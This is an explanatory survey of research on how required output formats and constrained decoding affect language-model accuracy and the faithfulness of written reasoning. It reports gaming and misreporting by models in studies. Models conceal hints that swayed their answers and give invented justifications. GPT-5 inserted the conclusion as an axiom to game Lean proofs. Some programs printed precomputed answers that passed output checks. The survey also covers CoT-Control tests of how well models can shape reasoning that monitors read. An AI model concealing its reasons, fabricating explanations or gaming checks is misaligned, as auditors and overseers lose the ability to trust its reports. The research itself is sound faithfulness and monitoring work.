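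The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, but it fits the collapse in accuracy under answer-only formats. Fan found something similar with forced function calling, which requires the model to reply with the arguments for a software function. GPT-4o-mini wrote the arguments without reasoning first and solved only 10% of the hard MATH problems. The theorem does not explain why accuracy also falls when the template has a free-text reasoning field, since a model can make that field as long as it needs.

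### Separating the request from the decoder

*The Format Tax*, by Lee and colleagues, examines that case. Every template had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. They tested six open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four closed ones: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles. For the main tests, they turned off the models' separate thinking mode.

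Lee and colleagues compared three conditions: a prompt that did not mention a format, a prompt that asked for a format without enforcing it, and the second prompt with constrained decoding. The difference between the first two measures the effect of asking for a format, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of constrained decoding.

Of 72 combinations of six open models, three tasks and four formats, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, requesting the format in the prompt was enough to produce the effect. Enforcing the format during decoding contributed in 15 and was the sole cause in three. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy stayed well below the free-form average of 61.5%. Describing the grammar in the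 prompt or adding worked examples did not remove most of the loss.

The decoder has a larger effect in some cases than on average. On the mathematics problems in JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points without decoder enforcement and 11.0 with it, so the decoder accounts for about 40% of the loss. For the smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, the loss rose from 11.9 points to 22.8.

A language model judge also scored essays and other texts 5 to 16 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when five models wrote them directly in LaTeX. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the lower scores were not simply a penalty for the markup.

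Three of the closed models showed almost no format tax without constrained decoding. Haiku 4.5 gained an average of 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Lee and colleagues can't say whether the newer models avoid the tax because of training on structured output or because of general improvements, since the developers haven't published enough about their training.

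GPT-5.4 nano did badly, however, when the decoder enforced a format other than JSON. With an XML grammar, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's training on structured output covered mainly JSON. Its good JSON results therefore don't predict how well it will handle a company's own XML format.

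### Length and lost answers

Requesting JSON can lower accuracy even when the template has a reasoning field, and Lee and colleagues point to output length as an explanation. Across about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Flips, or questions that a model got right in free form but wrong in the required format, were rarest when the two outputs had similar lengths and exceeded 40% where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most. The pattern was nearly the same with and without constrained decoding, which again suggests that the loss comes from the request for a format rather than from constrained decoding.

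This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 24% of correct free-form answers became wrong when the format was requested but not enforced. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%, so those changes alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points. It fell by only about 4, so formatting must also have turned many wrong answers into right ones. Much of the change in both directions probably occurred because models answer inconsistently on problems near the limit of their ability, where length is likely to vary too. A better test would hold length constant while changing the format.

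A required format sometimes improves accuracy by making a model reason more. In free form, Olmo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles, and a mandatory reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free-form answers by filling in a table before working through the clues. JSON made it reason in sequence instead, and its accuracy on the puzzles rose by 8.4 points. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also improved on the puzzles, and most of the free-form mistakes that a format corrected were real errors of logic. SmolLM3's gains on the science questions mean less, because its free-form score of 22.9% was below the 25% expected from guessing.

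### Evidence that the decoder matters more

Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same 500 mathematics problems and reached the opposite conclusion. Their JSON template listed steps, then an answer. The last column of the table shows their remedy, in which the model writes a free-form draft before the enforced JSON. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Free form | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Draft, then enforced JSON |
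|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The request cost at most 5.2 points, while enforcement cost a further 9 to 28.

One possible reason is that these models often did not follow the request. In a separate comparison, Reddy and colleagues counted an answer only if it was both correct and in valid JSON. Without enforcement, the 7B model scored 40.4% and the 14B model 47.0%, far below the 71.2% and 70.8% in the table. If the prompts were the same, many correct answers were not valid JSON. Some may have contained only a syntax error, but others may have been ordinary worked solutions, which the request barely affected because the model ignored it.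 Noncompliance can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues' models also produced valid output only about half the time without enforcement, and they still lost accuracy.

The age of the models probably matters too. Reddy and colleagues used models from 2024, while Lee and colleagues used mostly newer ones. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, enforcement hurt Llama 3.1 8B far more than the newer, similarly sized Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 4.4 points, though that measurement was noisy. The feasible-mass account predicts that enforcement will hurt a model less if it readily writes JSON, because the model already gives the allowed tokens a high probability and the decoder has little to change.

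A required format may hurt very small models the most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters often need to write out partial results, and that a rigid template makes them fit those results into fields designed for software. The worst outcome is a wrong answer in valid JSON, because the receiving program will accept it without an error.

### Formatting in a second pass

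If the model finishes reasoning before the format applies, neither the format request nor the decoder can interfere with the reasoning. Fan's delayed-format prompt worked this way within a single response. Lee and colleagues used two calls. In the first, the model answered without being told about a format, and in the second, it converted its own answer. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. The two-call method also recovered most of the lost writing quality.

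The second call seems able to raise accuracy above the free-form level. On GPQA, Olmo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher after reformatting than in free form. Reformatting may give a model another chance to settle on an answer, or make its answer easier for the scorer to find. Nemotron 3 Nano, however, was still 7 points below its free-form score after reformatting.

Reddy and colleagues' draft method also uses a second pass, but with constrained decoding, which guarantees valid output. Across six models and four datasets, it raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% compared with constrained decoding alone. But on the mathematics problems in the table, it closed only 33% to 76% of the accuracy gap between free-form answers and enforced JSON, and the 7B and 14B models recovered least. The second pass may not always have carried over the draft's answer correctly, or the scorer may have rejected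 some correct answers because of how the JSON expressed them.

Using a second model to convert the answer into the required format adds its own errors. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, found cases where the second model put a conversational phrase before a correct diagnosis, so exact matching counted it as wrong. In the Last Letter task, it sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one by removing stray hyphens or spaces. Developers who use a second model should compare its output with the original answer. The second pass also roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes users wait longer.

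### Reasoning in a trace first

A reasoning model can solve the problem in its trace and format only the visible answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by turning on thinking in the same six open models. Accuracy under a required format rose by an average of 9.2 points across 72 combinations, with significant gains in 43 and significant drops in 11. Thinking helped most on mathematics, where 22 of 24 combinations improved and none got worse, but it did not restore writing quality.

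Thinking also improves many free-form answers, so part of the 9.2-point gain comes from the extra reasoning rather than from protection against the format. A fairer comparison enables thinking both with and without a required format. In that comparison, the average effect of a format ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8, depending on the model and task. The models used similar amounts of thinking for a given question whether or not the prompt required a format, and at most 3% of the sentences in their traces mentioned formatting.

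Eight of the 11 losses were on logic puzzles, and the format may not have caused them. Olmo 3 7B's free-form score on the puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% when thinking was on. The researchers limited thinking to 8,192 tokens, so some traces may have reached the limit before they were finished.

ANY small token budget can run out before the model answers. In one run for *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for thinking and answering together. It used nearly all of them for thinking, and accuracy was 8.4%. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes the same failure in a decoder that starts constraining output when the reasoning trace ends. If the model never closes its trace, the answer is empty. If it skips the trace and answers directly, the closing marker may never appear, which leaves the answer unconstrained. Software that depends on valid output needs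 to handle both cases.

### Starting the constraint late

A decoder can also let the model reason freely and switch on the grammar partway through the same response. Banerjee and colleagues' decoder, CRANE, starts applying the grammar when the model writes "<<" and stops at ">>". On word problems that ask for a formula instead of a number, the nine models tested scored 2 to 10 points higher with CRANE than with unconstrained chain of thought. On a task that involves translating sentences into formal logic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0% unconstrained, 39.4% with the grammar throughout and 46.3% with CRANE. The grammar allowed reasoning in comments, which may be why enforcing it throughout did not lower the score. Enforcing it throughout also raised the share of translations that the logic software could read from 57% to 86%.

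*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen et al.) proposes a decoder called In-Writing, which constrains only the final answer. The model writes until it produces a trigger, and the decoder then adds a short JSON object. The choice of trigger strongly affects accuracy. When an opening brace could trigger the constraint, it sometimes cut off unfinished reasoning, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on GSM8K. The same model scored 93.4% when the decoder waited until the model tried to end its response.

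The next table compares this later trigger with enforcing JSON throughout and with having a second model extract the answer. The prompts contained no worked examples. The last two columns use the same reasoning text, so they differ only in how the answer was put into its final form.

| Model and task | JSON throughout | Second model | Late constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 86.5 | 86.9 | 88.8 |
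| Qwen3-4B, Last Letter | 41.9 | 57.5 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Shuffled Objects | 81.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 85.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Last Letter | 77.0 | 86.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Shuffled Objects | 92.7 | 94.9 | 95.1 |

The late constraint did best in five of the six rows. Some of its advantage on Last Letter comes from the grammar, which stops the model from putting spaces between the letters. Prompt wording also affects the comparison. In the later *Constrained Decoding* tests, which matched the prompt to the enforced format, Qwen3.5-9B's GSM8K scores for reasoning inside JSON and reasoning freely differed by only 2 points.

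Nguyen and colleagues also report much higher scores than CRANE on the formula problems, such as 59% against 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are not directly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues graded their own results by hand and accepted different ways of rounding, while Banerjee and colleagues used an automatic checker.

Late constraints can still corrupt an answer. In one GSM8K response, the model concluded that the answer was $52,500, but the JSON field contained "52". The grammar probably allowed digits but no comma, so the model closed the field early. $52,500 was also wrong, but the same truncation could ruin a correct answer.

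In-Writing adds only about 5 to 20 tokens, far fewer than a second call adds. However, decoders like this need the model's token probabilities, which many providers of closed models do not share. Developers who use those models usually have to rely on a reasoning trace or a second call.

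## Does a required structure make written reasoning less faithful?

Nearly all the experiments on JSON, XML and templates measure accuracy, and very few measure faithfulness. Studies by Fan and by Lee and colleagues separated the effects of prompt content, format and decoding, but neither tested whether the written reasoning had produced the answers. A direct test would add the same hints to the same questions, ask for free text once and JSON once, and compare how often the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer. No published study appears to have done this. Two experiments come fairly close, one with a template of subquestions and one with a fixed format for each step.

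### A template of subquestions

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two methods that required subquestions, each followed by its answer. In one, the model wrote everything in a single text, while in the other it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. For example, to determine whether two bands had the same number of members, it would answer a separate subquestion about the size of each band.

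The researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, and added material to the prompt that favoured a wrong answer, such as a user's suggestion. Higher numbers in the second and third rows mean the answer depended more on the written reasoning.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one text | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
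| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The template alone had mixed effects. The model's answers were three times as sensitive to inserted mistakes, which suggests that it relied more on what it had written. But cutting the reasoning short changed the answers only slightly more than before, and biased prompts swayed them more. Biased prompts lost most of their effect only when the model answered the subquestions without seeing them, so that improvement probably came from hiding the prompt rather than from the template.

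A model that has to split up a question also reasons differently, so this test did not isolate the effect of form. The last row shows only how strongly the bias affected the answers, not whether the reasoning mentioned it.

A newer experiment, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), used JSON itself and measured how far an emotional narrative shifted eight models' approve-or-deny decisions. The shift was −0.8% in free text and −0.5% with a JSON schema, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Because the narratives had almost no influence, the models had almost nothing to disclose in their reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether JSON makes disclosure less likely.

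### Unfaithful and inefficient steps

Faithfulness can also vary from one step to the next. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure whether a model relied on the earlier steps that appear to support each new one. A second language model reads the chain of thought and picks out, for every step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. Liu and colleagues call this set the step's semantic support. They then remove earlier steps from the tested model's context and record how much its predictions for the words of the step change:

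D₁ = KL( p(· | question, all earlier steps) ‖ p(· | question, support) )

D₂ = KL( p(· | question, support) ‖ p(· | question) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Each prediction also uses the part of the step already written, and the divergences are summed over the step's tokens. D₁ therefore measures how much the step depends on steps outside its support, and D₂ measures how much it depends on the support. The step's unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). Summing D₁ and D₂ over all the steps and the answer gives a score for the whole response.

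Inefficiency is the share of total dependence that belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer. A response can be faithful but inefficient if the model really does follow those steps, and even a short response can be inefficient.

Suppose a model solves the television question by writing that 30 of 100 people own a television, that 24% of 30 is 7.2, and that the other 22.8 owners have fewer than four. The final answer needs only the second step. If removing the first and third steps changes the model's prediction of "7.2%" by 0.05, and then removing the second changes it by 0.95, the answer's unfaithfulness is 5%. (These numbers are invented.) Nothing later needs the third step, so any dependence it has on earlier steps counts as inefficient.

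Most of the experiments required a template in which each step had a subgoal, some reasoning and a result. Liu and colleagues repeated the main tests without the template for one model, Qwen3-30B, on competition mathematics. Qwen3-30B reasoned in free form, and another model then divided the text into steps.

The main findings held with and without the template. In one test, the researchers gave the model its own earlier answer, said that an expert had endorsed it, and told the model not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% with the template and from 9.2% to 18.5% without it. Telling the model to avoid redundant reasoning reduced inefficiency in both cases. The model also tended to be less certain of its less faithful answers (rank correlation of 0.64 with the template and 0.48 without). Neither version showed a strong link between unfaithfulness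 and wrong answers.

Responses scored as more faithful with the template than without it. When no answer was planted, unfaithfulness in the final answer was 3.1% with the template and 9.2% without it. For the whole response, it was 17.7% with the template and 27.8% without it. Liu and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and the lower scores may not mean that the template made reasoning more faithful. The two versions divided the text into steps differently, which changes what counts as support. A result field may also lower the score simply by giving the model a line to copy into its answer.

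If a model can get 7.2% from the question alone, the ratio is also weak evidence of whether it did the calculation silently. The question stays in the context throughout, so removing steps changes almost nothing, and D₁ and D₂ are both close to zero.

### When the answer field comes first

If a schema puts the answer before the explanation, an ordinary language model must have worked out the answer in an earlier reasoning trace or inside its layers. The explanation may still be accurate, since a model that multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 internally could report the multiplication afterwards. But cutting or editing the explanation can't test whether it is accurate, because the model has already written the answer. Testers have to plant hints or check whether the explanation helps predict the model's other answers.

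Instructions can lead a model to answer before it reasons, even without a schema. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt instructing it to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model was right in all 100 attempts of a verification run. Jo then put the same four steps inside the system prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program. That prompt had more than 60 lines, including an instruction to lead with specifics. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Extended thinking was off throughout, so the model could not reason in a separate trace before responding.

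In a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk," then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. The later text contradicted the opening answer, although Jo describes it as a rationalisation of a decision already made. The scored attempts contain similar mismatches. With the second profile, seven responses recognised that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them counted as recommending driving. Software that stored only the opening answer would have recorded "walk" in the manual test, and the sound reasoning that followed would have had no effect on that record.

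Jo tested only one question on one model family. The long prompt also differed from the short one in many ways, including a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers, so the order of answer and reasoning may not have caused the whole drop.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, varied the order of reasoning and answer more carefully. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, scored about 23% when it had to answer first, far below its score when it reasoned first. LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, scored about 55% in either order. A masked diffusion model starts with every position in the response blank, predicts all of them at once, and keeps the tokens it is most confident about before predicting the rest again.

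In a diffusion model, an explanation that appears below the answer may have been finished first. Yu and colleagues tracked when LLaDA settled on its answers to arithmetic problems of increasing difficulty, with 256 rounds of prediction for each response. It settled on the answer to a simple sum after about 10 rounds and the answer to a nested calculation after about 203. When they forced it to fill in the text from left to right, it settled on its answers within about 13 rounds on average at every level of difficulty. Settling later did not guarantee a correct answer, and LLaDA got almost none of the hardest problems right.

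A developer can check whether order matters for a task by asking each question twice, once with the reasoning first and once with the answer first, as *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes. If the answers regularly differ, the written reasoning is probably affecting them. Matching answers are less informative. In one example from *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a fine-tuned vision-language model answered correctly in both orders, but its explanations were partly inconsistent with the answer.

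### What a log of visible answers misses

A reasoning model may choose its answer in the trace before it writes any JSON, so putting the reasoning field first does not solve the problem. In that case, the reasoning field is a second account of the decision and may differ from the one in the trace.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning trace with the visible answer in 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without authorisation. In the 10,506 responses that chose the wrong option the hint pointed to, Young searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

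| | Visible answer mentions the hint | Visible answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Of every 1,000 responses like these, about 328 would mention the hint in the visible answer and about 878 would mention it in the trace. A log that kept only a JSON answer field would contain no mentions, because the format has no place for them. An auditor reading that log would see a wrong answer with no sign of where it came from. Keeping the trace would not help in the 11.8% of cases where neither the trace nor the visible answer mentions the hint.

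The gap varied widely between models. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 visible answers. The gap also varied with the type of hint. When models followed a professor's hint, only the trace mentioned it in 38.7% of cases, compared with 62.7% for the improperly obtained answer key.

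Many of the visible answers were just a letter, so much of the gap may reflect brevity rather than concealment. But at least one GPT-OSS-120B trace included a plan for what to leave out, and some visible answers from other models contained invented reasons. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace included the fact that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported the correct option. Its visible answer instead supported the hinted option with an argument found nowhere in the trace, that diabetes dilutes the urine and so leaves fewer minerals to form deposits on the catheter. A required reasoning field could fill a company's records with such explanations, which look more informative than a bare letter but are more misleading.

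Young's percentages are rough. The keywords included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which may appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens but not in a one-letter answer. Some models would also have picked the hinted option without the hint, so not every unacknowledged hint had influenced the answer. The results also depend on how acknowledgment is detected. *Lie to Me*, Young's companion study of the same models and questions, used a language model as the judge and found that models acknowledged the professor hint least often, whereas in the keyword search they acknowledged it most openly.

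Young did not vary the output format, so the results don't show that JSON widens the gap. But they give developers who need to investigate wrong answers a reason to store the trace, if the provider releases it, alongside the structured output.

### When a solver computes the answer

Some required structures guarantee that the written reasoning determines the answer. For example, a model can be required to write a program or a set of formulas that other software runs to produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues' *Faithful Chain-of-Thought* (2023) was an early system that did this. For the television question, the model might write a program that multiplies 0.30 by 0.24. Changing 0.24 to 0.20 would then always change the output to 6%, whereas a model reading its own chain of thought might still give the original answer after the same change.

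The guarantee covers only the solving step. *Logic-LM* (2023), which pairs a language model with a logic solver, offers it only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. If the model writes 0.42 instead of 0.24, the solver will just as reliably compute the wrong answer.

Lean is a language in which software can check proofs. It checks that a proof follows from its axioms, but it has no access to the original English premises, so it can't check whether the axioms match them. A model translating a problem into Lean could therefore add the conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit this weakness. The models translated 303 logic problems into Lean and then tried to prove or refute each conclusion.

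Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and proof together. The models usually reported failure if they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. A language model judge examined 124 cases where the proof was valid but the conclusion was wrong, and rated the translation faithful in 95.

The researchers then split the work into two stages and told the models to keep the first-stage translation fixed while they wrote the proof. GPT-5 sometimes added axioms anyway, and in 59 of 105 such cases it added the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but it made first-stage mistakes that the judge missed. In one problem, answered in a single stage, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.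 In its trace, the model stated this interpretation and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but it output "True". Neither the proof checker nor the judge caught the problem, although the trace contained evidence of it.

Translation needs its own tests, and *FaithformBench* (2026) provides some for individual reasoning steps. It requires faithful translation of invalid steps as well as valid ones. If a translator corrected a mistake while converting a step into Lean, the checker would approve a step that the original model never wrote.

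A program can also be correct without doing any of the solving. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to turn scheduling, logic and planning problems into programs. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the reasoning traces contained some solving, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. Most of the programs still computed the answer from scratch.

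About 9% of the programs that ran took something from the answer in the trace. In 47 cases, the program printed an answer it had not computed, and 40 of these came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one scheduling task in Python. Running such a program does not check the answer. When the trace's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently reached a correct answer. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer from the trace passed, so testing outputs alone would not have distinguished them from programs that computed the answer.

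Warnings in the prompt reduced solving in the trace by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. In the television problem, the model would see placeholders instead of 30% and 24%, so it would have to write a program that multiplies the two shares and could not work out 7.2% in advance.

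## Do models follow format and style instructions inside their reasoning traces?

A developer can ask a reasoning model to think in numbered steps, in fewer than 80 words or without using a certain term. The instruction can affect the reasoning only if the model follows it, and most models rarely do. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each with one instruction about form. The models complied 57.3% of the time on average when the instruction applied to reasoning in the visible answer, but only 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning trace.

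None of the six models wrote its reasoning trace in JSON or capital letters when asked, although GPT-OSS-120B put its visible reasoning into JSON 75% of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to use fewer than five words in reasoning about 10 + 5. Its trace began by restating the request, which already took more than five words, and its answer was 15.

Some of the 15.6% is probably due to chance. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at a length that GPT-OSS-120B already stays under about 20% of the time. Of the 52 instructions to reason in a particular language, 14 named English, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27% on the language instructions.

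### How CoT-Control works

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, introduced a larger test called CoT-Control. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace. The problems include graduate-level science questions, calls to software tools and repairs to real programs. The instructions ask the model to leave something out (suppression), put something in (addition) or change how the text looks (style). Applied to the television question, they might produce traces like these:

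| Kind | Instruction | A trace that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Do not use the word "television" | 30 of 100 people are owners. 24% of 30 is 7.2. |
| Addition | Number each sentence | (1) 30 of 100 people own a television. (2) 24% of 30 is 7.2. |
| Style | Use only lowercase letters | out of 100 people, 30 own a television. 24% of 30 is 7.2. |

The score is the share of traces that fully comply, so a single slip makes a trace fail. In a study for the evaluation organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) describes a GPT-OSS-120B trace that failed because it contained one capital letter in otherwise lowercase text. The original suppression rules also penalise synonyms, but Nishimura-Gasparian allowed them.

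Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions inside their reasoning traces. The current version of the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". The researchers' first report, in March 2026, gave 2.7% for that model's traces and 61.9% for its visible answers. OpenAI, which collaborated on the test, rules out misunderstanding as the cause. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

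### Size, training, length and difficulty

In two families of open-weight models, larger models complied somewhat more often, though the gains shrank at the largest sizes. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer and when the problems were harder. It also fell more than tenfold in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it declined after reasoning training across four model families. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly.

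The strict scoring could explain part of the effect of length. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of using a forbidden word in any one sentence. A 10-sentence trace then complies 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but a 100-sentence trace complies only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), even though the model has the same control over each sentence. Harder problems usually need longer traces, so they would lower the score in the same way.

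Kwon and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from length. Each of their models followed trace instructions less often on the question sets where it got more answers wrong, and this remained true after they corrected for trace length. But each model's correlation rests on only five question sets. Difficulty probably reduces compliance in visible answers too. For Qwen3-235B, compliance was 69.8 points higher in the visible answer than in the trace on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME. If trace compliance also dropped on AIME, compliance in the visible answer must have dropped much further.

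The finding about reinforcement learning may not apply to the newest models. Control over the trace rose rather than fell across OpenAI's models, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. One possible reason is a broader mix of training tasks, since the OLMo model's reinforcement learning used only mathematics, where following style instructions earns no reward. But the GPT-5 figures alone can't show which change in training was responsible.

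### How the trace begins

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, looked for where reasoning traces first break an instruction. They examined four instructions that apply from the first word, such as writing in capitals or numbering each sentence. About 98% of the traces that failed did so at the first word.

Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B began almost every trace with "Okay", whatever the instruction. The instructions made compliant openings more probable, but the total probability of those openings stayed below 0.25% on average. When the researchers changed how the trace began and added examples of compliant reasoning, average compliance rose from 8% to 49% for Qwen and from 3% to 37% for OLMo. The original scores therefore greatly understated both models' ability to write in an unusual style.

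An accumulation of small slips over a long trace can't explain failures at the first word. It better explains failures like one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, in which GPT-OSS-20B began by alternating capital and lowercase letters as instructed, then drifted back to normal writing.

In these results, the probability of a compliant opening, which is the feasible mass at the first token, is below 0.25%. The decoder can still guarantee the style, but the model may then be reasoning in a way it rarely used during training.

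GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, is easier to steer. It scored 50% with instructions alone, while Qwen3-32B scored about 8% under the same rules. These figures are not comparable with the CoT-Control scores because Van Deventer and colleagues gave partial credit and used only eight instructions.

### Training models to comply

Nishimura-Gasparian tested whether a little training could make traces easier to control. For each of four open models, the training examples were traces that the model had written without any instruction, edited to obey one by, for example, deleting commas, capitalising every letter or translating the text. The models were trained on 240 such examples, covering the six kinds of instruction in ReasonIF, and then tested on a 900-task subset of CoT-Control.

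Average compliance on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The instruction to use capitals appears in both tests, but excluding it only reduced the gain from 5.9 to 5.0 points. Compliance improved most on instructions about letter case, avoiding words and adding given sentences. Nishimura-Gasparian concludes that the models already had the ability and that training only brought it out, which agrees with the evidence about openings. If 240 examples are enough to raise compliance, a developer could also make traces more controllable by accident while training for something else.

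An average of 8.8% is still low, and developers have little reason to train on these instructions deliberately. The two tests are also similar in structure, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well models can control their traces in other settings, such as a long programming task.

### Does obeying cost accuracy?

A simple comparison between traces that comply and traces that don't would be misleading, because models comply more often on easy questions. The training experiments give some indirect evidence. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on edited traces and then tested it on their 300 questions:

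| Training examples | Trace compliance (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 77 |
| 238 | 27 | 73 |
| 953 | 44 | 68 |

The drop from 77% to 73% is about 12 questions and could be chance. The drop to 68% is less likely to be chance. Kwon and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, since the training questions differed from the test questions. The training itself may therefore have lowered accuracy, regardless of the style the model wrote in. Nishimura-Gasparian found mixed effects on accuracy across the four models.

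By contrast, feedback raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points and also improved accuracy. When a trace broke its instruction, Kwon and colleagues pointed this out, without mentioning the answer, and asked the question again. But the model could read its first attempt during the second, and often needed fewer words as a result, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that obeying the instruction helped.

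Some instructions leave little room for reasoning. One CoT-Control task requires the model to write "meow" between all the other words. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B discussed doing this but never started. After training it complied, but the trace contained no coherent reasoning. Numbering the sentences is far less disruptive, so an average over all instructions is a poor guide to how much any particular one disrupts reasoning.

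Low compliance also weakens the evidence from experiments that ask for a style and find no loss of accuracy. If a reasoning model is told to think tersely and its scores stay the same, it may have written its usual trace. Researchers need to report how often the traces followed the instruction, and ideally compare accuracy on the same questions when the style is only requested and when it is enforced.

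### Leaving out specified content

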